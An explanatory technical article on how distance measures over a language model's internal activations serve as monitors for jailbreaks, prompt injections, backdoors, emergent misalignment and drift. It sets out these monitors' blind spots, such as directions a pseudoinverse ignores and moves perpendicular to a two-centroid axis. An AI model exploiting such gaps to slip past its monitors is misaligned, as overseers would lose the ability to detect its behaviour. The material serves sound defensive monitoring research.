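# Distance measures between a language model's internal states for detecting anomalies and drift

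## What a monitor compares when it measures distance inside a model

A language model produces each word by computing long lists of numbers, called its internal states, which anyone who runs the model can record. A distance measure takes two of these lists, or one list and a collection of others, and returns a single number for how far apart they are. To monitor a model, developers record its internal states on ordinary inputs, measure how far new states are from these, and raise an alarm when the distance is too large. An alarm may point to an unfamiliar kind of input, a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the model's safety training), or a slow change in the inputs the model receives or in the model itself.

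The mathematics is much older than this use. P. C. Mahalanobis, a statistician who had been comparing measurements of human skulls, published the distance named after him in 1936, and C. R. Rao used Fisher information to measure distance between probability distributions in 1945. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied Mahalanobis distance to the features inside image classifiers, where it separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than Euclidean distance did.

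### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector h at one layer and one token position, and it has d coordinates. GPT-2 Small, an early model that researchers still use, has 12 layers and d = 768. Qwen3-0.6B, a small modern chat model, has 28 layers and d = 1,024. In large models d can reach the tens of thousands.

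Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on one position at a time. Neither step replaces the vector. Both add to it, as Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write:

h (after layer ℓ) = h (after layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

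This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and every layer reads its input from the stream and adds its result back. An activation at layer 10 therefore contains the original token vector plus everything that layers 1 to 10 have added. The paper also points out that the stream has no privileged axes. An engineer could rotate the whole space, and the weight matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so a single coordinate of h need not mean anything by itself.

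After the last layer, the model rescales the activation at the final token position (a step called layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. That matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary (50,257 rows in GPT-2 Small), so the product is one score, called a logit, per token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The full list of probabilities is called the output distribution.

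### Layer, position and reference set

Whoever builds a monitor has several decisions to make before any distance enters, and they can matter as much as the distance.

There is no settled choice of layer to monitor, because different problems show up at different depths. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) measured the uncertainty of a provisional next-token prediction taken from each layer. Signs of jailbreaks were concentrated in the intermediate layers and weaker at the final one. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) measured jumps in activation between adjacent layers in four models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. Jailbreaks produced their largest anomalies in early layers, while prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes)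 showed up in the middle layers and backdoors (behaviours planted in training and set off by a trigger) in the later half, at a depth that varied by model. The two studies may disagree about jailbreaks because they measured different quantities. Min and colleagues call their pattern preliminary, and their detector combines all layers.

Other designs use known attacks to choose layers. *TrajGuard* (2026) keeps eight layers, selected using jailbreaks that its evaluation does not reuse. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) compares the last layer with a "critical" one, the layer in the second half of the network that best separates 125 harmless prompts from 125 harmful ones. Both methods require examples of what the monitor should catch, so they lose part of the advantage of learning from normal data alone. Selecting layers this carefully may not always be worth the effort. In *External Observers May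 See More Clearly* (2026), a detector of hallucinations (fluent but false statements) did at least as well with five attention and five feed-forward layers drawn at random as with layers selected by a published heuristic. But that was one random draw on one small model, and the detector was a trained classifier, which, unlike a plain distance, can learn how to weight the layers it receives.

A text of 500 tokens produces 500 activations at every layer, so the monitor must also either choose one position or pool them all into a single vector. Many designs use the last position because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which means that only the last activation can draw on the whole text. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested the options on MOOD, their benchmark of seven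 kinds of misaligned conversation. Their monitor combined a Mahalanobis score with the output of a guard model, a separate classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise unsafe conversations. With activations from the guard model itself, the combination caught an average of 44.8% of the misaligned conversations using the last token, 40.6% using the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens, and 39.3% using the mean. With activations from the same network before its safety training, all three options caught between 39.3% and 40.0%. In this test, the last token had a clear advantage only in the network whose training signal had passed through that token, so the advantage may not hold for other networks.

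Monitors differ in which tokens they use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages activations over all tokens at the second-to-last layer. Min and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, so their monitor decides before the model writes anything. *TrajGuard* tracks the activations as the model generates its answer.

The reference set is the collection of activations recorded on normal inputs, and it defines what the monitor treats as normal. Min and colleagues use 200 examples, and *Hiding in Plain Text* uses about 1,200. The range of inputs covered can matter more than the number of examples. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language missing from their reference data, the guard-plus-Mahalanobis monitor flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set, without changing the distance formula, reduced that figure to 7.6%,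 and the monitor still caught 44.8% of misaligned conversations, the same share as before. Some monitors also keep a second collection, of bad examples. *AdaptiveGuard* measures an input's distance to the average safe input and to the average unsafe one, and uses the smaller distance, so it treats an input as unfamiliar only if it is far from both.

### Three comparisons under one name

Papers use the word "distance" for three different comparisons, and a measure that suits one of them may be useless for another.

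Comparing one state with another measures the size of a particular change. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 rewordings of each, every one differing from the original by a single token. They then measured the distance between each original and its rewordings, using the token vectors at the model's input, before the first layer. This kind of comparison uses no reference set, so a large distance does not show that either state is unusual.

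Anomaly detection compares one state with a reference set. It usually measures the new activation's distance from the reference mean and compares it with the distances of normal activations from that mean. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the reference data.

Drift detection compares one population of states with another, for instance this week's traffic with last month's. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) uses such a comparison to detect people who copy a commercial model by sending it thousands of queries. Each query looks like something a normal user might type, so the detector classifies a window of 1,500 queries as a whole. It uses vectors from a separate sentence encoder rather than the target model's activations, but the same reasoning applies to activations. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny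 and Zaytsev, 2026) uses hidden states. It pools the token-level states of a prompt and of the model's response, then counts how many of the prompt's states have another prompt state as their nearest neighbour. If both sets came from the same source, they would be mixed together and the count would stay near what chance predicts.

These comparisons cannot replace each other because each can miss a change that the other detects. Suppose every activation in a window of 1,500 shifts by 0.2 standard deviations along one direction. No single activation looks odd, but the average of 1,500 independent values has a standard error of 1/√1500, or about 0.026 standard deviations. The average has therefore moved by nearly eight standard errors, which makes the drift easy to detect. Now suppose instead that one activation lies ten standard deviations out and the rest are normal. Anomaly detection finds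 it, but the window's average moves by less than 0.007 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from noise.

### A common form for the distances

Write δ for the difference between two activations, or between an activation and the reference mean. The main distances in this field share the form

d² = δᵀMδ

where M is a square table of weights with one row and one column per coordinate. The expression multiplies every pair of coordinates of δ by the matching entry of M and adds up the results. If M is diagonal (zero everywhere off the main diagonal), what remains is a weighted sum of squares, and each diagonal entry says how much its direction counts. The distances differ in where M comes from:

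- For Euclidean distance, M is the identity matrix, and every direction counts equally.
- For Mahalanobis distance, M is Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the reference set's covariance matrix, so a direction counts for less the more normal activations vary along it.
- For Fisher distance, M is the pullback Fisher metric G, which weights a direction by how much a small step along it changes the output distribution.

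Cosine distance, which compares the angle between two vectors, is the one common measure that does not fit this mould directly.

Take a toy model with three coordinates. Let Σ = diag(100, 1, 1), so that normal activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the others, and let G = diag(0.0001, 0, 0.09). Three displacements then have these lengths:

| Displacement | Euclidean | Mahalanobis | Fisher |
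|---|---|---|---|
| a = (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| b = (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| c = (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

For a, the squared Mahalanobis length is 10²/100 = 1, and the squared Fisher length is 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01, so the Fisher length is 0.1. The other rows are calculated the same way. By Euclidean distance, a ranks first because it is the longest arrow. By Mahalanobis distance, b ranks first because its step of 3 along the second axis is three standard deviations in the reference data, while a's step of 10 along the first axis is only one. By Fisher distance, c ranks first even though it is the shortest arrow, because the output is most sensitive to changes along its axis.

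Each of these rankings can be right, depending on what the monitor is for. A monitor meant to catch unusual internal processing, even if it hasn't yet affected the output, must detect b. One meant to catch changes in what the model is about to write should be sensitive to c and can ignore b.

Real models also have many directions with zero Fisher length, like b in the toy example. Cavanagh and colleagues explain why this is true of the input. A message of n tokens enters as n × d numbers, but it affects the next token only through one final activation, which in their models has d coordinates. At least (n − 1) × d input directions must therefore have zero Fisher length. For a ten-token message to GPT-2 Small, that is 6,912 out of 7,680. Zero length is a local property, however, and they note that a direction with no effect at one point can have one further along the path. G also covers only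 the next token, and below the last layer, a change that doesn't affect the next token can still affect later ones through attention.

Σ stays fixed once the monitor has its reference set, whereas G depends on the model's current internal state. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) gives a formula for G at the last layer that contains the current token probabilities. Under G, the same displacement can therefore have different lengths in different contexts.

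### KL divergence

The usual yardstick for "effect on the output" is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two output distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

with the sum running over all tokens; the unit is the nat. It is zero only when p and q are equal. It is also lopsided. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), KL(p‖q) is 0.37 nats and KL(q‖p) is 0.51. Cavanagh and colleagues avoid having to pick a direction by averaging the two, which gives the symmetric KL divergence, here 0.44.

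Fisher distance is directly related to how much the model's output changes. For a small change δ in the internal state, the KL divergence between the outputs before and after is approximately ½δᵀGδ. In the toy example, c should shift the output by about 0.045 nats, a by 0.005, and b by nothing. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, checked the approximation in 99 measurements on 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, nudging activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted constant. These nudges were deliberately small, but the gap between a new input and the reference mean is often not small, and the approximation is not guaranteed to hold for larger gaps.

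### From a distance to an alarm

A monitor turns a distance into a detector by flagging every case whose distance is above a set threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags, and recall is the share of the cases it should catch that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two anomalous ones score 2.5 and 5. Flagging every score above 4 gives no false positives but catches only one of the two anomalies, a recall of one half. Lowering the threshold to 2 catches both anomalies but also flags half the normal inputs. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores above a random normal one. In this example, the anomalous input scores higher in six of the eight possible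 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance.

A score can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the low false positive rates that a deployed monitor needs. In one test, Lee and colleagues applied the basic Mahalanobis score to an image classifier trained on small photographs, with pictures of house numbers as the foreign data. The score reached an AUROC of 0.939, but at a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images, it caught only 54.5% of the house-number pictures.

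Setting the threshold requires only normal data. Feng and colleagues score 2,160 normal test conversations and set the threshold so that 1% of them, about 22, score above it. They then measure recall on the misaligned sets at that threshold. Their false positive rate is 1% by construction, because they count false positives on the same conversations they used to set the threshold. A deployed monitor has to use a threshold set on past data, so its false positive rate on new data may differ.

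The actual false positive rate can be above or below its target. Min and colleagues aimed for 10% with their 200 normal examples. They scored each example with a detector fitted to the other 199, since an example that helps define the mean and spread will look closer to normal than it should. The average false positive rate on fresh inputs was still between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of normal batches and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results, which should give a false positive rate of about 5%, but they got 0.3%. This is probably because their detector averages each incoming window's score over 20 reference batches, while the calibration scores came from single pairs and so varied more.

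## Euclidean and cosine distance, and their dependence on coordinates

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two activations u and v:

‖u − v‖ = √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (u_d − v_d)²)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, and cosine distance is one minus the similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_dv_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length, or norm, of u. For u = (3, 4) and v = (6, 8), the Euclidean distance is 5 but the cosine distance is 0, because v is u doubled. If two vectors have the same length L, their squared Euclidean distance is 2L² times their cosine distance. The two measures can therefore rank pairs differently only when the vectors differ in length.

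### Scores built on the two distances

The simplest anomaly score is the distance from a new activation to the centroid (mean) of the reference set. It works well when normal activations form one round cloud. But if a chatbot's users write in English or Japanese and each language forms its own cluster, the centroid falls in the empty space between the clusters, and a strange input that lands there gets a low anomaly score.

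Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this by comparing the new activation with individual reference activations. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) scales every activation to length 1 and takes the Euclidean distance to the k-th closest reference. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials (unrelated to Feng and colleagues' benchmark of the same name), also scales activations to length 1 but averages the distances to the 20 or 50 closest references. Because all the vectors have the same length, these Euclidean distances depend only on the angles between them.

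A monitor with examples of attacks can use two centroids, a benign one μ_b and a malicious one μ_m, and ask which is closer. Subtracting the squared distances gives

‖h − μ_b‖² − ‖h − μ_m‖² = 2h·(μ_m − μ_b) + constant

The terms in ‖h‖² cancel, so this score is a linear classifier that depends only on h's component along the direction from the benign centroid to the malicious one. An activation can move any distance perpendicular to that direction without changing the score. The score therefore separates benign inputs from malicious ones but can miss an input that resembles neither. *AdaptiveGuard* tries to catch such inputs by using the smaller of its two distances. A thesis by Xu applies the nearest-neighbour version to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with separate reference regions for benign answers, refusals and harmful compliance.

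The two-centroid score captures direction, which a single distance does not. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) illustrates this with models that gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after training on narrow bad data such as insecure code. Adding random tokens to the end of a prompt changed how malicious the answers were. In three models, these changes were almost uncorrelated with distance from the training data (−0.06 to −0.12) but were correlated with position along a fitted direction (0.53 to 0.75). Fitting that direction required answers already scored for malice, so a monitor that has only normal data can't use this method.

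### The reparameterisation argument

All of these scores depend on the coordinates in which the model happens to store its activations. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) explains why this is a problem. Suppose the next layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W, and let A be any invertible matrix.

1. Replace every activation h by Ah.
2. Replace the next layer's weights W by WA⁻¹.
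3. The next layer now computes (WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh, exactly as before, so every output of the network stays the same.
4. The difference δ between two activations has become Aδ, and its squared length has changed from δᵀδ to δᵀAᵀAδ.

In the common form δᵀMδ, the change of coordinates takes M from the identity matrix to AᵀA. A suitable A can produce any M that gives every direction a positive length. We therefore cannot determine from the network's behaviour which of these distances is right.

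For example, let W = (3, 1), put the reference mean at the origin, and take the activations u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2). The outputs are 3 and 2, and v is farther from the mean. Now stretch the first coordinate tenfold and change W to (0.3, 1). The outputs are still 3 and 2, but u has moved to (10, 0) and is now five times as far out as v. A monitor that would have flagged v first now flags u first, in a network that does exactly the same thing. Angles change as well: the 45° between (1, 0) and (1, 1) shrinks to about 6°. (Mahalanobis distance escapes the problem, because Σ changes along with the activations.)

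Cain measured the effect by inserting such changes into two small trained networks. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations shifted by 0.13 on average. Each activation kept roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours. In the other, a classifier of photographs, a transformation that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of the images.

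In a related experiment, Picozzi tested whether pairs of language models agree about which texts are close together and which are far apart. Across ten unmodified models, the rankings had a mean correlation of 0.88 when distances came from the output distributions and 0.62 when they were cosine distances between mid-layer activations. Picozzi then applied a random invertible transformation to each model's activations, at nine strengths, and compared 21 pairs of models. Agreement fell steadily with the strength of the transformation on three activation-based measures, including cosine and nearest-neighbour comparisons. Output-based agreement was guaranteed to stay constant because the transformations don't change any outputs, so the informative result is the decline in the activation-based measures. A monitor compares states inside one model, so Cain's neighbour counts are the closer analogue.

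### What training does to the coordinates

One could reply that people monitor a specific deployed model, which has one set of weights and one set of coordinates, and that those coordinates may be good ones.

The architecture rules out most alternative coordinate systems. Transformers normalise the residual stream before each step reads it, and most recent open models do so with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. *ARO* (2026) notes that RMSNorm still permits the rotations that Elhage and colleagues described. An uneven stretch A changes the root mean square, so adjusting the weights alone cannot undo it. Undoing it would require inserting A⁻¹ as an extra step before every normalisation, and ordinary training does not produce such a network. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) points out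 that this subtraction and LayerNorm's separate scaling of each coordinate break even the rotation symmetry, unless both operations are folded into the neighbouring weights.

Most developers train with the optimiser Adam, which also treats the coordinate axes as special because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) solved a small matrix-fitting problem in several rotated coordinate systems from the same starting point. Plain gradient descent found the same solution every time, up to rounding error, but with Adam a rotation changed the solution by about a third of its size. There are traces of this in language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each coordinate of one model to the best-correlated coordinate of another. The mean correlation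 was 0.27 with the trained axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap, but the trained axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models.

I don't think this evidence supports Euclidean distance much, however, because a Euclidean monitor would measure the same distances in the trained axes and in rotated ones. Supporting the reply would require evidence that training determines how much each direction is stretched.

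*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model, each trained from a different random start. A dictionary of features learned from one copy failed on the others, but after a single rotation to line up the two copies, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. A rotation could not have lined them up so well if their main directions had very different scales. The smaller directions may still differ, because large directions contribute most of the variance. At least in this model, training seems to produce much the same Euclidean distances each time. However, it could also consistently give a huge scale to directions that carry little information.

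### Dominant coordinates and growing length

In trained transformers, a few coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, usually at a single token position, and hardly change from one input to the next. Researchers call these values massive activations. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they act as built-in biases for attention, and removing them can make the model worse. They appear only in the intermediate layers, and the affected coordinates spike together, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes.

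The size of the largest activations varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance there, while other models needed hundreds. A Euclidean score that works on Llama may therefore fail on Qwen for reasons unrelated to the inputs.

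Averaging over tokens makes the problem worse. Suppose one coordinate is 8,000 at the first token and near zero at every other token. Its average is about 160 in a text of 50 tokens and 16 in a text of 500, a difference of 144. If 1,000 other coordinates each differ by 1 between the two texts, they contribute a distance of only about 32. The score would mostly reflect the difference in text length. A monitor that uses only the last token avoids this effect of length.

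The optimiser seems partly responsible for these outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that did not develop the usual outliers. Its developers had replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid special axes. So the process that makes the coordinates non-arbitrary may also make them unsuitable for Euclidean distance.

Activations also get longer with depth, because each layer adds to the running sum in the residual stream. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the length of the mean activation rises from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 across those of Gemma-2. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that both the average length and the distance between nearest neighbours grew across the hidden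 layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. If two vectors at an angle of 60° both grew in length from 35 to 379 while keeping that angle, the Euclidean distance between them would also grow from 35 to 379, about elevenfold, while their cosine distance would stay the same.

This growth can mislead anyone who compares layers. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* (ICML 2026) measured distances between prompts at successive depths, using meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and strings of random tokens. Euclidean distance generally increased with depth in all three groups, mainly because all the vectors grew longer. On its own, this increase would suggest that the model separates random strings much as it separates real topics. Differences between topics became visible only with centred cosine distance, which subtracts the mean activation before comparing angles.

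Raw distances grow with depth, so the last few layers will dominate the total if a monitor adds up distances from several layers. This growth isn't a problem for a monitor that compares one layer only with references from the same layer.

### What cosine distance repairs, and what it leaves

Cosine distance ignores vector length, so whether it is a good choice depends on how much the model uses length. Vardhan and Teja (2026) tested this directly in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, where activations typically have a length of 15 to 25, they changed either only the direction of each activation vector or only its length, moving it the same Euclidean distance in both cases. They then measured the increase in the model's loss, which is its error at predicting the next token.

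| Euclidean size of the change | Loss increase from turning | Loss increase from changing length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.009 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 3.757 | 0.700 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 7.750 | 5.433 | 1.4 |

Euclidean distance treats the two changes in each row as equal, but when the changes were small, turning the state damaged the predictions far more. The ratio is smaller for large changes, probably because the predictions are already close to useless. The result also held in Pythia-1.4B and in OPT-1.3B, a model from another family.

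But the pattern reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, where small changes in length did about five times as much damage as changes in direction. Vardhan and Teja suspect the normalisation, since TinyLlama uses RMSNorm and the other models use LayerNorm. That can't be the whole explanation, because both kinds divide out the vector's overall scale. The reversal still matters because many recent models use RMSNorm. Even in Pythia-410M, length mattered for grammar. On a test of subject–verb agreement, changes of size 5 cut accuracy by 20.4 percentage points when they altered length and by 1.6 when they altered direction. *The Tell-Tale Norm* also links longer activations to critical steps in a model's reasoning, a signal that cosine distance would miss because it ignores length.

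In practice the loss may often be small. Guda, in a post on the forum LessWrong, found that residual-stream states in the models tested had very similar lengths, so they differed mostly in direction. When lengths are that similar, Euclidean and cosine distance give nearly the same ranking.

Cosine distance depends on the origin, and activations lie in a cloud far from it. In GPT-2's last layer, the distance from the mean to the average state for a token type is only about 0.3 times the mean's length. Two states with unrelated deviations from the mean would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.92, because both contain the mean. Subtracting the mean fixes this, but it also moves the centroid to the origin, which makes cosine distance to the centroid undefined. The monitor then has to compare angles with individual neighbours or with a chosen axis. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026)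 uses a chosen axis in small Qwen models, with an anomaly score based on angular deviation.

Dividing by length stops a very long vector from dominating the others, but a coordinate much larger than the rest can still largely determine a vector's direction. For example, two activations that share one coordinate of 100 have a cosine similarity of about 10,000/11,000, or 0.91, even if their other 1,000 coordinates are all of size 1 with unrelated signs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found this effect in real models, where the token with the massive activation pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the input. Centring removes a large constant coordinate by subtracting the mean, but a coordinate that varies widely among normal inputs will still dominate both the angle and the Euclidean distance until the monitor divides it by its normal spread.

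Some directions appear to have low variance only because the sample happened to vary little along them. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and the monitor has twice as many samples as dimensions, the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices. The score then gives the direction with the smallest estimate nearly 12 times the weight it should have. With ten times as many samples as dimensions, the smallest estimate is about 0.47, and the weight is still about twice what it should be.

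These errors also make new inputs look more anomalous than they are. The average squared distance of the reference activations from their own mean is exactly d for any data. For new Gaussian inputs from the same source, with n = 2d, the average is about 2d. A threshold based on the reference activations' own distances would flag almost every normal input, so Min and colleagues score each calibration example with a detector fitted to the others.

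Shrinkage reduces the errors by mixing the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + α λ̄ I

Here λ̄ is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. Each variance λ becomes (1 − α)λ + αλ̄. A direction with an estimated variance of zero therefore gets αλ̄, which makes the matrix invertible. At α = 1, the score is Euclidean distance from the mean, up to a constant factor.

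## Whitening and Mahalanobis distance: letting normal data set the scale

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the reference mean in units of the normal spread, so a coordinate that swings widely on ordinary inputs no longer dominates the score. Building the detector takes four steps:

1. Record n activations h₁, …, hₙ on normal inputs, at one layer and with one rule for choosing the token position.
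2. Compute their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which is the average of (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ over all n activations.
3. Invert Σ.
4. Score each new activation h with d² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ).

The score also accounts for correlations. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from a mean at the origin, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second is larger because (1, −1) is unusual for this data, with one coordinate above its mean and the other below.

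If normal activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, ranking them by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by improbability. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show in *How is BERT surprised?* that d² equals twice the negative log of the Gaussian density, minus a constant that is the same for every activation. The distance can also be computed for non-Gaussian data, but it then loses this meaning.

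### Whitening and per-coordinate scaling

Whitening does the same calculation as a change of coordinates. Let Σ^(−1/2) be the symmetric matrix that gives Σ⁻¹ when multiplied by itself, and replace each activation by

z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

The covariance matrix of the new vectors is Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2), which is the identity, so they have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. Their squared length is zᵀz = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), so Mahalanobis distance is simply Euclidean distance after whitening. (Some papers on language models also use "whitening" for a transformation built from the unembedding matrix, which needs no reference data and belongs with Fisher-based distance.)

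After whitening, a monitor can use any Euclidean method, not only distance to the mean. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), which finds defects in images of industrial products, whitens the features of all image patches with one estimated covariance matrix and then searches for nearest neighbours. Nearest-neighbour search suits reference data that form several clusters, because the overall mean may lie in a region with no data.

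A simpler measure divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation and ignores the correlations. This is the same as setting every off-diagonal entry of Σ to zero, so people often call it diagonal Mahalanobis distance. In the example above, it gives 1.41 for both points, so it doesn't separate the strange one from the other. But it stops a single huge coordinate from dominating the score, and it requires less computation and far fewer estimates. For d = 4,096, there are 4,096 variances, compared with about 8.4 million distinct entries in the full matrix.

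Min and colleagues use both versions, with only 200 normal examples. They apply the diagonal version to the change in activation between each pair of adjacent layers, which gives one score per layer. They then standardise those 28 to 48 scores and combine them with a full Mahalanobis distance, so a disturbance spread over several layers can raise the final score even if no single layer stands out. Even for so few scores, 200 examples are not enough to estimate the inverse covariance matrix reliably, so they stabilise the estimate with shrinkage (explained below).

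How much the correlations help depends on the data. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to activations from the second-to-last layer of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with d = 768, using 1,000 ordinary English sentences. They then gave the detector pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and counted how often the unacceptable sentence got the higher total score. This happened in 83.0% of pairs with the full covariance matrix, 75.5% with a diagonal one, and 75.2% with a single variance for all directions, which amounts to squared Euclidean distance, so nearly all the gain over Euclidean distance came from the correlations.

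In the same experiments, rare words lay far from the mean and common words lay near it in the lower layers of all three models tested, though this effect faded towards the upper layers. A monitor that uses an early layer may therefore respond more to unusual vocabulary than to unusual content.

### Invariance to changes of coordinates

Cain's objection to Euclidean distance was that someone could replace every activation h by Ah, adjust the next layer's weights to match, and so change the distances without changing the network's behaviour. This doesn't affect Mahalanobis distance, and the proof takes two lines. Under this replacement the mean becomes Aμ and the covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ, so the new squared distance is

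(Ah − Aμ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Ah − Aμ) = (h − μ)ᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹A⁻¹A(h − μ) = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

In the earlier example, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2). If the two coordinates are uncorrelated in normal data and have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, then u is two standard deviations from the mean and v is one. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold moves u to (10, 0) but also raises that coordinate's standard deviation to 5, so u is still two standard deviations from the mean.

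The diagonal version has only part of this protection. Stretching individual coordinates doesn't change its distances, but rotating the space does, because a rotation changes which correlations the diagonal version ignores.

Invariance removes an arbitrary choice, but the resulting distance can still be the wrong one, because whitening gives every direction the same spread on normal data, whether that direction carries meaning or noise. The proof also assumes that the monitor recomputes μ and Σ after the change and that Σ is invertible, which it may not be with realistic amounts of data.

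### Estimating the covariance matrix

Subtracting the mean from n activations leaves n vectors that add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 dimensions. With 200 activations and d = 4,096, at least 3,897 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero. The covariance matrix is then singular, and the formula would divide by zero in those directions. A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, leaves them out of the score, so an activation can move any distance along them without changing its score.

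In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) measured how much detection suffers when the covariance matrix is estimated from too few examples. They trained RoBERTa to classify requests to an assistant, with five examples of each kind, and used Mahalanobis distance to detect requests of other kinds. When they estimated the covariance matrix from the same 60 training examples, the AUROC was 0.850. Estimating it from about 30,000 examples, with the training set unchanged, raised the AUROC to 0.989. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar requests, the false positive rate fell from 38% to 4%. Most of the improvement in AUROC came with the first 400 examples, still fewer than the model's 768 dimensions, so a singular covariance matrix can work well, presumably if the directions it leaves out matter little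 for the task.

Having more samples than dimensions doesn't solve the whole problem. To see why, it helps to split the distance into separate directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, do:

d² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

The directions are the principal components of the reference data, so they are uncorrelated. Along each direction, λ is the variance (an eigenvalue of Σ) and y is how far the new activation is from the mean. A direction with a hundredth of another's variance gets a hundred times its weight.

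The directions with the smallest estimated variance are also the most likely to have badly wrong weights, because some of them only happened to vary little in the sample. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the monitor has twice as many samples as dimensions. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, the estimated variances will run from about 0.09 to 2.9. The score then gives the direction with the smallest estimate nearly 12 times the weight it should have. With ten times as many samples as dimensions, the smallest estimate is about 0.47, and the weight is still about twice what it should be.

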